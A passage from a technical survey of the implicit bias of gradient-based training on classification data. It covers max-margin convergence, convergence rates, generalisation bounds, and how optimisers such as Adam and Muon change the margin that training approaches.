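Soudry and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a dataset in the plane. Its support vectors are (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), labelled +1, and their negatives, labelled −1. Another 12 points lie farther from the boundary. The solution is ŵ = (0.5, 0.5), a quarter of the sum of the two positive support vectors. It points along (1, 1) and has a margin of √2. If w is (2, 0), it classifies all four support vectors correctly but gives (0.5, 1.5) a score of 1 and (1.5, 0.5) a score of 3. The first point then has e² (about 7.4) times as much influence on the next step as the second. That step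 moves w roughly along (0.26, 0.58), which turns it towards (1, 1).

The exponential tail is essential to this result. If the slope of the loss shrank only as a power of the score, an example with twice the score of another would always keep a fixed fraction of the other's influence, so examples far from the boundary would continue to affect the direction. Nacson and colleagues later showed that with power-law tails the limit is in general not the max-margin direction.

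The log log t term arises only when some support vector has the coefficient αₙ = 0. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two points, (γ, 0) and (γ, γ₂), both labelled +1, where 0 < γ₂ < γ < 1. The max-margin direction is (1, 0), and both points lie on the margin, but ŵ is a multiple of the first point alone. The second point keeps increasing the second coordinate of w, but by less as that coordinate grows, so the second coordinate grows like log log t while the first grows like log t. The direction of w still converges to (1, 0), but more slowly.

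### A slow approach

The loss falls like 1/t, but the gap between the current margin and the largest possible one shrinks only like 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues showed that these rates are tight, meaning that some datasets attain them. If the gap is c/log t, halving it means doubling log t, and so squaring the number of steps. The gap after a thousand steps is halved after a million steps and halved again after a trillion.

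The slowness comes from the remainder ρ(t), as a change to the example shows. If we drop the 12 other points and let (0.5, 1.5) and its negative occur 100 times as often as (1.5, 0.5) and its negative, the max-margin direction stays the same, because it depends only on where the points are. But for w to settle along (1, 1), the two kinds of points must have equal total influence, so each copy of the frequent point must have a hundredth of the influence of the rare one. The frequent point's score must then be higher by log 100, or about 4.6. This difference remains, and becomes unimportant only because both scores keep growing. The equations for gradient flow on the average exponential loss, starting from zero, can be solved almost exactly.

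| Time t | Training loss | Angle between w and (1, 1) | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 24° | 1.01 |
| 10⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 18° | 1.13 |
| 10¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 10° | 1.27 |
| limit | 0 | 0° | 1.41 |

Between t = 10⁶ and t = 10¹² the loss falls by a factor of a million, while the gap in the margin only halves, from 0.29 to 0.14. Someone watching only the training loss would see no reason to continue training, even though the boundary would still be turning. Other methods can close the gap much faster. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), it shrinks like 1/t for normalised gradient descent and like log t/t² for accelerated methods.

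In this example w starts at an angle of 26° to (1, 1), so at t = 10³ it still has almost the whole turn to make. On other datasets w turns much faster at first. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, observed this in simulations and proved a partial version of it. If every example has norm at most 1 and the margin is γ, an early phase brings the cosine of the angle between w and the max-margin direction up to about γ, or up to √γ on favourable datasets. For γ = 0.1 these cosines correspond to angles of 84° and 72°, much larger than those reached in the simulations. The bound on the length of this phase also treats γ as a constant and grows doubly exponentially as γ shrinks, so the theory does not yet explain how quickly w turns in practice.

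### Validation loss can rise while validation error falls

Soudry and colleagues showed that a single lasting mistake on a validation set (labelled examples kept out of training) can make the validation loss grow without limit, even if the number of mistakes is falling. Practitioners often stop training when this loss starts to rise, which can therefore be misleading. Suppose the max-margin classifier gets one validation example wrong, with a score of −0.5 under ŵ. Since w is about ŵ log t, the logistic loss on this example is about 0.5 log t, which is 3.5 after a thousand steps and 6.9 after a million. The losses on correctly classified examples shrink towards zero and cannot offset this growth.

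They found the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD, momentum and a constant step size. The norm in the table is that of the last layer's weights.

| Epoch | Norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
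| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell by over a quarter, which is good evidence that the two can move in opposite directions. The experiment is weaker evidence that a growing margin reduces the error, since most of the improvement came while the network was still misclassifying training examples. From epoch 400 on, the error fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The theorem also does not cover this network, because all its layers change together during training.

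Soudry and colleagues concluded that one should monitor the validation error instead of the validation loss. This is sensible advice if only the predicted label matters. If the classifier's scores also serve as probabilities, a rising validation loss is a problem, because the classifier is assigning increasingly high probabilities to wrong labels.

### Intercepts and networks

The theorem covers boundaries through the origin. To allow other boundaries, one usually adds an intercept b to the score by giving every input an extra coordinate equal to 1. Gradient descent then minimises ‖w‖² + b² subject to the margin conditions, whereas the standard SVM minimises ‖w‖² alone. For a positive example at (1, 2) and a negative one at (1, 0), the SVM boundary is the horizontal line x₂ = 1, at distance 1 from both points. Gradient descent converges to the line x₂ = (1 + x₁)/2, which is tilted by 27 degrees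 and lies 0.89 from each point. The position of the origin can therefore change the boundary that gradient descent finds, though it does not affect the SVM boundary.

Soudry and colleagues proved a limited extension to networks, for cases where gradient descent trains a single layer, the loss goes to zero, and the ReLU inputs eventually stop changing sign on every training example. The network's score on each training example is then a linear function of the trained weights, so the theorem applies to those weights. The proof also works for the Leaky ReLU. It would therefore cover the network of Brutzkus and colleagues, whose output weights are fixed, if gradient descent trained it on the logistic loss and its Leaky ReLU inputs eventually stopped changing sign.

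Even then, the result shows only that the weights approach the shortest vector that fits the data with the final activation pattern. It does not predict which pattern training reaches, and different patterns can give very different functions away from the training points. Soudry and colleagues also pointed out that nonlinear networks can have many max-margin solutions with equally short weights, so further biases must determine which one training finds.

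### Test error after finitely many steps

The theorem describes the training set, and a separate argument is needed to get a bound on test error from a large margin there. The slow convergence rate makes it difficult to get such a bound from the theorem. Shamir (2020) pointed out in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data* that if we know only that the distance to the max-margin direction is about 1/log T after T steps, we need more than about e^(1/γ) steps to be sure of a positive margin on every example. For γ = 0.01, that is about 10⁴³ steps.

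Shamir avoided the problem by requiring only a reasonably large margin on most examples. We again assume that every input has length at most 1. The argument is simplest for gradient flow on the exponential loss, starting from zero.

1. After time T, the training loss is some ε no larger than 1/(γ²T).
2. The max-margin direction, scaled to length log(1/ε)/γ, has a loss of at most ε. Because the loss is convex, gradient flow never moves away from this vector, so w is at most twice as long as it is.
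3. An average loss of ε means that most examples have a high score. Since w is short, most of them also have a large score relative to its length.

For γ = 0.1 and T = 10⁶, at least 99% of the training examples have a margin of at least 0.025, a quarter of the best possible margin. If the whole population is separable with margin γ, standard margin bounds then give a test error of at most 1/(γ²T) + 1/(γ²n), up to constants and logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples. Shamir proved similar bounds for gradient descent and SGD.

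The second term has the same order as the perceptron's bound, and no learning method can do much better in the worst case. So on separable data the guarantee holds even if gradient descent does not get close to the max-margin direction. Training longer may still help on a particular dataset, but the worst-case bound stops improving once T is about n.

Schliserman and Koren (2022), in *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond*, reached a similar bound for the logistic test loss itself, log²T/(γ²T) + log²T/(γ²n), without using margins. They measured stability, meaning how much the trained classifier changes when one training example is left out. Earlier stability bounds got worse at least in proportion to the number of steps, while theirs depends on the training loss and so stays small as training continues. Ignoring constants, with γ = 0.1 and a million examples,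 the bound stays below 1 until T is about 10⁴³. The test loss does grow without limit, but on separable populations that growth can take an enormous number of steps to matter.

Their follow-up, *Tight Risk Bounds for Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Schliserman and Koren, 2023), extended the bound to nearly all smooth convex losses that fall to zero and proved that it is close to the best possible for each rate of decay. The lower bound uses a distribution with a rare example that is often missing from the training set. Gradient descent gives this example a wrong score that grows with the weights. This raises the risk much sooner for a loss that decays like 1/score than for losses that decay faster. With γ treated as a constant, the bound for the 1/score loss is about T^(−1/3) + T^(2/3)/n. For a million examples, it is 0.02 after a million steps but reaches 1 after a billion, so early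 stopping is important for such losses. These bounds describe rates and are of little use as numerical guarantees, since the proof allows a constant of up to 100,000. *Multiclass Loss Geometry Matters for Generalization of Gradient Descent in Separable Classification* (Schliserman and Koren, 2025) showed that for exponential tails, the bound can grow either logarithmically or linearly with the number of classes, depending on the geometry of the loss.

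All these bounds get worse when a few unusual examples make γ small. *Stochastic linear optimization never overfits with quadratically-bounded losses on general data* (Telgarsky, 2022) removed much of this dependence for SGD that uses a fresh example at every step. After t steps, the bound depends on a margin that a fraction 1/t of the population may violate. In one simulation, two kinds of points made up 90% of the data and two rarer kinds the rest. Over 400 steps, SGD moved mainly in the direction that suits the common points, and only slowly turned towards the max-margin direction, which the rare points determine. The early direction already had a low loss, so here too SGD performed well long before it approached the limit that Soudry and colleagues describe. Telgarsky's method also gives a bound of about t^(−1/3) for a distribution with no gap between the classes.

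If the inputs have enough dimensions, a training set can be separable even when its labels are noisy, and the max-margin classifier then fits the noise. Wu and colleagues studied this case with Gaussian inputs and labels drawn at random from a logistic model. They proved that as gradient descent continues, the classifier's logistic loss on new data grows without limit, and its predicted probabilities stay wrong by at least a constant amount. If training stops at the right time, both the loss and the probabilities approach the best possible values as the training set grows.

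The error rate can also rise. For a class of these problems, Wu and colleagues proved that every classifier with zero training error has an error rate at least about 1/√(log n) above the lowest possible, where n is the number of training examples. Halving this lower bound requires raising n to the fourth power, whereas early-stopped gradient descent needs only polynomially many examples to reach a small excess error. In a simulation with 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions, test error was lowest at an intermediate stage and rose as gradient descent began to fit every label. Following the advice to keep training past zero training error can therefore increase test error when labels are noisy. However, the theorem does not give a practical stopping rule, because its stopping time depends on the true weights, which are unknown.

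## How the optimiser and step size change the result

Soudry and colleagues measured the size of w by its Euclidean length, which suits gradient descent. One can also measure it by the largest absolute value of any coordinate, or by the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. Each of these measures is a norm with its own maximum margin, and different training methods approach different maximum margins.

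On the four points from the first section, the margin is largest in the direction (1, 1) under all three norms. The best direction depends on the norm if we keep only (2, 1), labelled +1, and (−2, −1), labelled −1. The correct score of both points is then 2w₁ + w₂, and the margin is this score divided by the norm of w.

| Direction of w | Margin with Euclidean length | Margin with largest coordinate | Margin with sum of absolute values |
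|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.24 | 2.50 | 1.67 |
| (1, 1) | 2.12 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| (1, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With a fixed Euclidean length, the score is highest when w points along (2, 1). If only the largest coordinate is limited, both weights should be as large as allowed, which gives (1, 1). If the sum is limited, all the weight should go to the first coordinate, which adds twice as much to the score per unit, so the direction is (1, 0). The choice of limit affects predictions. The direction (1, 1) assigns the point (−0.5, 0.8) to the positive class, while the other two assign it to the negative class.

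### Steepest descent in any norm

Steepest descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for its size, as measured by a chosen norm. For this pair of points, the negative gradient always points along (2, 1). If the norm is Euclidean length, steepest descent is gradient descent and moves along (2, 1). If it is the largest absolute coordinate, the method is sign descent. A step can then change every coordinate by the full amount, so the method uses only the signs of the gradient and moves along (1, 1). If the norm is the sum of absolute values, the method is coordinate descent, which changes only the coordinate with the steepest slope and moves along (1, 0). Starting from zero, each method moves straight along the max-margin direction for its norm.

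Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, proved that on any separable dataset, steepest descent on the exponential loss approaches the maximum margin γ, measured in the norm that defines its steps. This holds from any starting point if the steps are not too large. Each step lowers the logarithm of the loss by at least γ times the amount by which it can increase the norm of w, up to corrections that stay bounded in total. The smallest score is at least the logarithm of 1/loss, so it grows at least γ times as fast as the norm, and the ratio of the smallest score to the norm tends to γ.

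Without a limit on the step size, w can converge to a direction that doesn't maximise the margin. This can happen with AdaBoost, a classical method that combines many weak classifiers and is equivalent to coordinate descent on the exponential loss. If AdaBoost chooses each step to minimise the loss exactly, the steps can become infinitely large.

For some methods, the final direction depends on the starting point and the step size. AdaGrad, for example, divides each coordinate's step by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients. Gunasekar and colleagues showed that this sum stays finite on separable data, so the first few gradients continue to affect every later step.

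### SGD and very large steps

Neither random sampling nor a large step changes the direction gradient descent converges to. Nacson, Srebro and Soudry (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that SGD with a small enough constant step on the logistic loss converges to the Euclidean max-margin direction for almost all separable datasets, at the same rates as gradient descent. The step can stay constant because the gradient of every example goes to zero, and the sampling noise goes to zero with it. SGD usually needs shrinking steps to stop that noise from moving the weights around.

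The theorem of Soudry and colleagues also requires a step size small enough that the loss never rises. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss*, removed this condition. With a larger constant step size, the loss goes up and down at first, but after finitely many steps it falls steadily.

Gradient descent can converge with steps larger than the standard theory allows. For the average logistic loss on two points, (1, 4) and (1, −1), both labelled +1, the theory allows steps up to about 0.91. From w = 0, a step size of 0.9 lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.43 and then to 0.33. With a step size of 16, the first step goes to w = (8, 12), which misclassifies (1, −1), and the loss rises to 2.0. The second step corrects the mistake and brings the loss down to 0.000004. A step of 16 is safe from then on, because the logistic loss flattens as it falls.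 *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) reports later work showing that large-step gradient descent still approaches the Euclidean maximum margin, at the same rate as with small steps.

### Adam

Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, keeps running averages of each coordinate's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. When the gradient changes slowly, the result is close to +1 or −1 in every coordinate, so Adam behaves much like sign descent.

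*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proves that Adam approaches the maximum margin for the largest-coordinate norm. The proof assumes that every step uses all the examples and that the step sizes shrink to zero while their sum is infinite. If the step sizes shrink like 1/√t, the gap to the maximum margin after t steps is at most of order t^(−1/4). Halving this bound takes 16 times as many steps, whereas halving the bound for gradient descent requires squaring the number of steps.

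In practice, Adam adds a small constant ε, by default 10⁻⁸, to the denominator. Once the gradients are far below ε, the denominator hardly changes and Adam becomes gradient descent with momentum, so its limit is the Euclidean max-margin direction. Zhang and colleagues left ε out because people seldom train long enough to reach this stage.

*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* supports this choice by estimating how many steps Adam needs. For step sizes that shrink like t^(−a), with a between 1/3 and 1, Adam's updates start to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps that grows only as a power of log(1/ε). But reaching a fixed Euclidean margin larger than the largest-coordinate solutions achieve takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε. By the time the updates resemble gradient descent, w is already long, and gradient descent adds to it only logarithmically,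 so changing its direction takes extremely long.

A rough calculation for (2, 1) and (−2, −1) ignores the running averages and uses the exponential loss with ε = 10⁻⁸ and a constant step size of 0.001. After about 6,000 steps, w is near (6, 6) and the gradient is about as small as ε. w then takes about 7 × 10¹⁵ steps to turn to the direction (3, 2), a little over halfway to (2, 1). The paper's experiments on random data show the same delay. With ε = 10⁻¹¹, 83% of the difference in Euclidean margin between the two solutions remained when the updates already closely followed the gradient.

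The batch size is a more serious complication, because language models aren't trained on all the data at every step. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) studies Adam with one example per step, taken in a fixed cycle. Adam's denominator is then computed from an average of the squared gradients of single examples, which can be large even where the gradients cancel in the sum. One of the paper's datasets is (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3) and (4, −4, 4, −4), all labelled +1. Within each example, all coordinates have the same absolute value, so the denominator is the same for every coordinate and dividing by it doesn't change the direction of the update.

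On such data, Baek and colleagues proved that per-sample Adam converges to the Euclidean max-margin direction, provided the loss goes to zero and the steps shrink at a suitable rate. Here that direction is (19, 13, 11, 5). Full-batch Adam instead maximises the largest-coordinate margin, which requires the first two weights to be equal, as in (8, 8, 7, 1). On most data, per-sample Adam converges to neither direction, and its limit depends on the dataset. Signum, which takes the sign of the averaged gradient, keeps the largest-coordinate bias at any batch size if its momentum is close enough to 1. Adam's limit is still unclear for realistic batch sizes, which lie between one example and the whole dataset.

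### Muon

Muon is an optimiser designed for matrices, which hold most of a neural network's weights. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it. A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts along different perpendicular directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Muon keeps the directions of the gradient matrix but aims to set all its nonzero singular values to 1, much as sign descent keeps the sign of each nonzero coordinate and sets its size to 1. Without momentum, and if the singular values are set to exactly 1, Muon is steepest descent for the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value.

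Fan and colleagues proved that this idealised method, spectral descent, maximises the spectral-norm margin for linear classifiers with several classes, where the weight vectors of the classes form a matrix. With suitably shrinking steps, the gap to the maximum margin closes at a rate of about 1/√t. They also extended the result for Adam to several classes, with a rate of t^(−1/3) that does not depend on the number of classes.

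Muon as used in practice has a different limit. It divides the gradient by its size plus a constant of 10⁻⁷, then approximates the singular-value step with five rounds of a polynomial formula. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that with a fixed number of rounds, a positive constant and small enough steps, Muon ends at the same Euclidean margin as gradient descent. As with Adam, this is because when the gradient is much smaller than the constant, the formula multiplies it by a nearly fixed number.

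Their main example is the matrix version of our pair, a single input with 2 and 1 on its diagonal. The Euclidean solution weights the two entries 2 to 1, and the spectral solution weights them equally. In runs of 500,000 updates, Muon's ratio moved towards 2, and it moved earlier when the constant was larger. Without the constant, Muon still does not reach the spectral solution with the usual five rounds. The ratio stays between 5/9 and 3/4, so the smaller entry gets the larger weight. Muon reaches the spectral margin if the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the training time, at least for a simpler polynomial than the usual one. The theorem does not give a time for the switch to the Euclidean margin, and with a constant of 10⁻⁷ the switch may come long after any real training run would end.

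The results are weaker for homogeneous networks. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Vardi and Kempe, 2024) covers steepest descent, and *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) covers Adam without ε and idealised Muon. In both cases training is biased towards KKT points of the margin problem in the norm that matches the optimiser, but these points need not have the largest margin.

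### Which features the optimisers use

None of this shows that one optimiser generalises better than another, as *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) points out. These results also don't determine which features a network will use. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a straight boundary and a bent one are both KKT points, whether the margin is Euclidean or largest-coordinate, so they analysed the course of training instead of its limit.

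One analysis uses data with one negative cluster on the left and two positive clusters on the right, one above the other. The first coordinate alone separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is bent and uses both coordinates. Gradient flow provably turns every hidden unit of a two-layer ReLU network towards the first coordinate, so the boundary is straight. Sign descent moves both coordinates by equal amounts, so units with positive output weights end up along (1, 1) or (1, −1), and the boundary bends. The proof assumes unlimited data and a linear loss. In a simulation with 5,000 examples and the logistic loss, Adam also learned a bent boundary, but its test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher.

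The differences were often larger when a simple feature was misleading at test time. The worst group in the table is the combination of label and misleading feature on which the network did worst.

| Test | Accuracy with SGD | Accuracy with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with a coloured patch, colours swapped at test time | 66.6% | 86% |
| MNIST-CIFAR, worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| MNIST-CIFAR, worst group, digit blacked out | 1.7% | 20.6% |
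| MNIST-CIFAR, worst group, last layer retrained on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Waterbirds (bird photos), worst group | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| CelebA (faces), worst group | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs), worst group | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| CivilComments (online comments), worst group | 43.7% | 69.6% |

Each image in Shah and colleagues' MNIST-CIFAR dataset has a handwritten digit above a photo of a car or truck. In this version, the photo always determines the label, and the digit matches the label 95% of the time. The Adam-trained network's worst-group accuracy was 14.2%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it still mostly followed the digit in that group. When the digit matched the label 99% of the time, worst-group accuracy fell to 0.2%. The results after retraining the last layer show that Adam's hidden layers held more information about the photo. Adam therefore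 reduces the neglect of complex features but is far from removing it.

The four benchmarks are weaker evidence. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the gaps are smaller than the variation between Adam's runs. On CivilComments, SGD also had a much lower average accuracy, 73.0% against Adam's 83.7%. Vasudeva and colleagues tried two learning rates for Adam on the text datasets but only one for SGD, so part of the gap may be because SGD trained the language model less well.

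Dragutinović and colleagues found that a bias towards one feature can also help. They lit a single pixel in images of handwritten digits, at a position that revealed the label, and tested the networks on digits without this cue. SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright. They explain this with linear networks, where gradient descent learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest, while spectral descent learns them all at the same speed. SGD's bias therefore helps when the strongest feature still predicts the label at test time. Strength here differs from the simplicity that Shah and colleagues measure by counting the linear pieces of a decision boundary.

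In another experiment, a network had to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats, but saw only 14 of the 49 combinations in training. SGD and spectral descent both fitted those 14. The network trained with SGD also handled the other 35, because it had learned a representation shared by all the formats, whereas the one trained with spectral descent had memorised each combination separately.

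According to *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026), noise from small batches makes Muon learn features one after another, which restores a form of simplicity bias that full-batch Muon lacks.

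## Ji and Telgarsky: non-separable data, deep linear networks and convergence in direction

The theorem of Soudry and colleagues covers linear classifiers on linearly separable data. Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky went beyond this setting in three papers between 2018 and 2020. They first allowed any dataset, then replaced the linear classifier with a deep network without activation functions, and finally studied nonlinear networks. Their guarantee for nonlinear networks is weaker, because the weights converge in direction but not necessarily to the direction with the largest margin.

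### Logistic regression on any dataset

A small dataset shows what happens when no linear classifier fits the data. It has one positive example at (1, 0), and two positive examples and one negative example at (0, 1). Every linear classifier gets at least one of the three examples at (0, 1) wrong, because their labels differ. The first coordinate is a reliable feature, and the second is a noisy one that has a positive label in two of three cases.

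The total logistic loss is

log(1 + e^(−w₁)) + 2 log(1 + e^(−w₂)) + log(1 + e^(w₂)).

The first term keeps falling as w₁ grows. The gradients of the other two terms with respect to w₂ have opposite signs and cancel when e^(w₂) = 2, so w₂ converges to log 2, or about 0.69. The classifier then predicts that the point (0, 1) is positive with probability 2/3, which equals the fraction of its labels that are positive. For gradient flow on the average loss, starting from zero, w₁ + e^(w₁) = 1 + t/4, so w₁ grows like log t.

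| Time t | w₁ | w₂ | Angle between w and (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 5.5 | 0.69 | 7.2° |
| 10⁶ | 12.4 | 0.69 | 3.2° |
| 10¹² | 26.2 | 0.69 | 1.5° |

The weight on the noisy feature becomes negligible relative to the norm of w, but it does not itself tend to zero. The noisy feature therefore still determines the predicted label at (0, 1), where the reliable feature is zero. With enough training, though, even a small nonzero value of the reliable feature outweighs the noisy one. For example, a new point at (−0.1, 1) has a score of 0.14 at t = 10³ and −0.55 at t = 10⁶, so its predicted label changes during training.

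Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, proved that every dataset splits in this way. An example belongs to the separable part if some weight vector classifies it correctly without misclassifying any other example. A score of zero does not count as a misclassification. Here (1, 0) is such a vector for the first example. The other three have none, because any vector that classifies one of them correctly misclassifies another.

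Let S be the subspace that the remaining examples span, here the vertical axis. Within S, the loss on those examples has a unique minimum v̄, here (0, log 2). The separable part has a max-margin direction ū orthogonal to S, here (1, 0). Gradient descent from zero follows the ray v̄ + rū, with r growing without limit. On separable data there are no remaining examples, so v̄ is zero and the result agrees with that of Soudry and colleagues. If the separable part is empty, w converges to the finite vector v̄.

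With a constant step size, the loss approaches its minimum quickly, at a rate of (log t)²/t, but the direction converges slowly. The theorems bound the squared distance between w/‖w‖ and ū by a multiple of (log log t)/log t. The paper's abstract omits the word "squared", which makes the rate look better than it is. The bound on the distance itself is the square root of this, or about 0.44 after a million steps if we ignore constants. For almost all separable datasets, the formula of Soudry and colleagues gives a distance of order 1/log t, or about 0.07. Ji and Telgarsky acknowledged that this earlier rate was better and left open whether it can be achieved on non-separable data. In the example the distance is about 0.69/log t, so their bound is loose there.

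The square comes from the proof, which bounds a cosine. For separable data and the exponential loss, the argument is short. Assume that no example is longer than 1 and that the largest possible margin is γ.

1. Each step lowers the logarithm of the average loss by at least γ times the length of the step, apart from corrections that add up to at most 1. Since w is no longer than all the steps together, the logarithm of the loss is at most 1 − γ‖w‖.
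2. The example with the smallest correct score contributes its own loss to the average. Its score must therefore be at least γ‖w‖ − 1 − log n, where n is the number of examples.
3. If we flip the sign of the negative examples, ū is a weighted average of the support vectors divided by γ. Hence ū·w is at least the smallest score divided by γ, and the cosine of the angle between w and ū is at least 1 − (1 + log n)/(γ‖w‖).

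The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them, and ‖w‖ grows like log t. On non-separable data the loss does not go to zero, so the proof uses the loss minus its minimum instead.

On separable data, a method from 2024 converges faster than normalised or accelerated gradient descent. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that the method uses exponentially adaptive steps and has a linear rate, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor per step.

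### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, W_L⋯W₁x, with no activation function in between. It can represent only linear classifiers, but training it differs from training a linear classifier directly, because the loss is not a convex function of the matrices and many combinations of matrices have the same product.

In *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks* (2018), Ji and Telgarsky proved that gradient flow on separable data still brings the loss to zero. All the matrices grow without limit, and each one, divided by its size, approaches a matrix of rank one. Such a matrix responds to only one input direction and produces outputs along only one direction. Neighbouring layers also align, so that each layer's output lies along the direction to which the next layer responds. With the logistic loss, the product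 of the matrices converges to the max-margin direction, so depth does not change the boundary that training approaches.

This happens because, during gradient flow, the difference between W_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1} and W_kW_kᵀ stays constant for each pair of neighbouring layers. The last matrix is a single row, so it has rank one. If all the differences start at zero, the matrix before it has the same nonzero singular values and so also has rank one, and so on down to the first layer. If the differences start at other values, they become negligible as the matrices grow. The sum of a matrix's squared entries exceeds its squared largest singular value by at most a constant D, which depends only on the starting weights. If D is 4 and the squared entries sum to 400, the squared largest singular value is at least 99% of that sum.

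Alignment also helps to prove that the loss reaches zero. Without alignment, two large matrices can have a small product if their directions do not match, and the gradient could then become tiny while the loss is still high.

The theorem requires a nonzero gradient at the start and a starting loss no higher than that of a classifier that scores every input zero. Both conditions hold if the first matrix starts at zero and the product of the others is nonzero. Training can fail if these conditions are not met. For example, the network f(x) = abx has two scalar weights, a and b. If it is trained on one positive example at x = 1, starting from a = 1 and b = −1, gradient flow keeps b = −a and shrinks both weights towards zero, so the score never becomes positive.

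Ji and Telgarsky also proved the result for gradient descent, but with step sizes that shrink as the weights grow. For a three-layer network, the permitted step size falls with the fourth power of the size of the largest layer's weights, so the theorem does not cover the constant step sizes common in practice. The max-margin part of the result assumed that the support vectors span the input space, a condition they removed in 2020.

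Ji and Telgarsky looked for the same effect in AlexNet, a nonlinear image network, trained with SGD on CIFAR-10. For each of the three fully connected layers, they measured the ratio of the weight matrix's largest singular value to the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This ratio is 1 for a matrix of rank one, and its minimum possible values for the three layers were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.32. The measured ratios were much higher than these minimums, but the layers did not reach rank one, so the effect was only partial. Ji and Telgarsky called the experiment preliminary.

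### A margin that never falls

For nonlinear networks, Ji and Telgarsky built on *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, in which Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li studied homogeneous networks of any depth. The normalised margin is the smallest correct score divided by ‖θ‖^L, where θ is the vector of all the weights. Because this margin can fall for short periods during training, Lyu and Li replaced the smallest score with log(1/total loss), where the total loss is the sum of e^(−score) over the examples. With correct scores of 3 and 5, this gives 2.87 instead of 3. The value is at most log n below the smallest score, and after division by ‖θ‖^L the difference vanishes as the weights grow.

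They proved that under gradient flow this smoothed margin never falls once the total loss is below 1. At each moment, one part of the weights' motion lengthens θ and another turns it. Lengthening alone multiplies every score by the same factor as ‖θ‖^L, and log(1/total loss) then grows by at least that factor. Turning lowers the loss further without lengthening θ, so the smoothed margin rises whenever the direction changes.

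Since the smoothed margin also has an upper limit, it converges, and the normalised margin converges to the same value. Lyu and Li then showed that every limit point of θ/‖θ‖ lies along a KKT point of the problem of finding the shortest θ that gives every example a correct score of at least 1. At a KKT point,

θ = Σ λₙyₙ∇f(xₙ), with λₙ ≥ 0, and λₙ = 0 whenever yₙf(xₙ) > 1,

where the gradient is with respect to the weights. For a linear classifier, ∇f(xₙ) is the example itself, and this is the condition that Soudry and colleagues derived for ŵ. *ImpMIA* (2025), which uses these equations to infer which examples were in a network's training set, points out that training with weight decay leads to an equation of the same form. Training always ends after a finite time, when the conditions hold only approximately. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2025) bases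 its analysis of how to remove an example's influence on such approximate KKT points.

The theorem requires a total loss below 1, which means that the network already classifies every training example correctly. For 50,000 examples, the average exponential loss must be below 0.00002. The theorem thus describes the late phase of training, and a separate argument must show that training reaches that phase. The theorem of Brutzkus and colleagues does not show this, because it covers only the hinge loss.

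In this late phase the loss falls like 1/(t(log t)^(2−2/L)) and ‖θ‖ grows like (log t)^(1/L), so the margin improves slowly. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits. Its normalised margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs with a constant step size, and about 0.0012 with a step size that increased as the loss fell.

For ReLU networks, Lyu and Li covered only gradient flow, because their proof for gradient descent assumes a smooth network. *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (Schechtman and Schreuder, 2025) extended the result to SGD with constant steps on ReLU-type networks. If the network already classifies the data with a positive normalised margin, the direction of its weights approaches the set of critical points of that margin.

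### Why the direction settles

Lyu and Li left open whether the direction of the parameters converges. It could keep moving among KKT points with the same margin, and the network's predictions would then keep changing. They gave an example of a smooth homogeneous function, based on a surface shaped like a Mexican hat, on which the direction of gradient flow circles forever.

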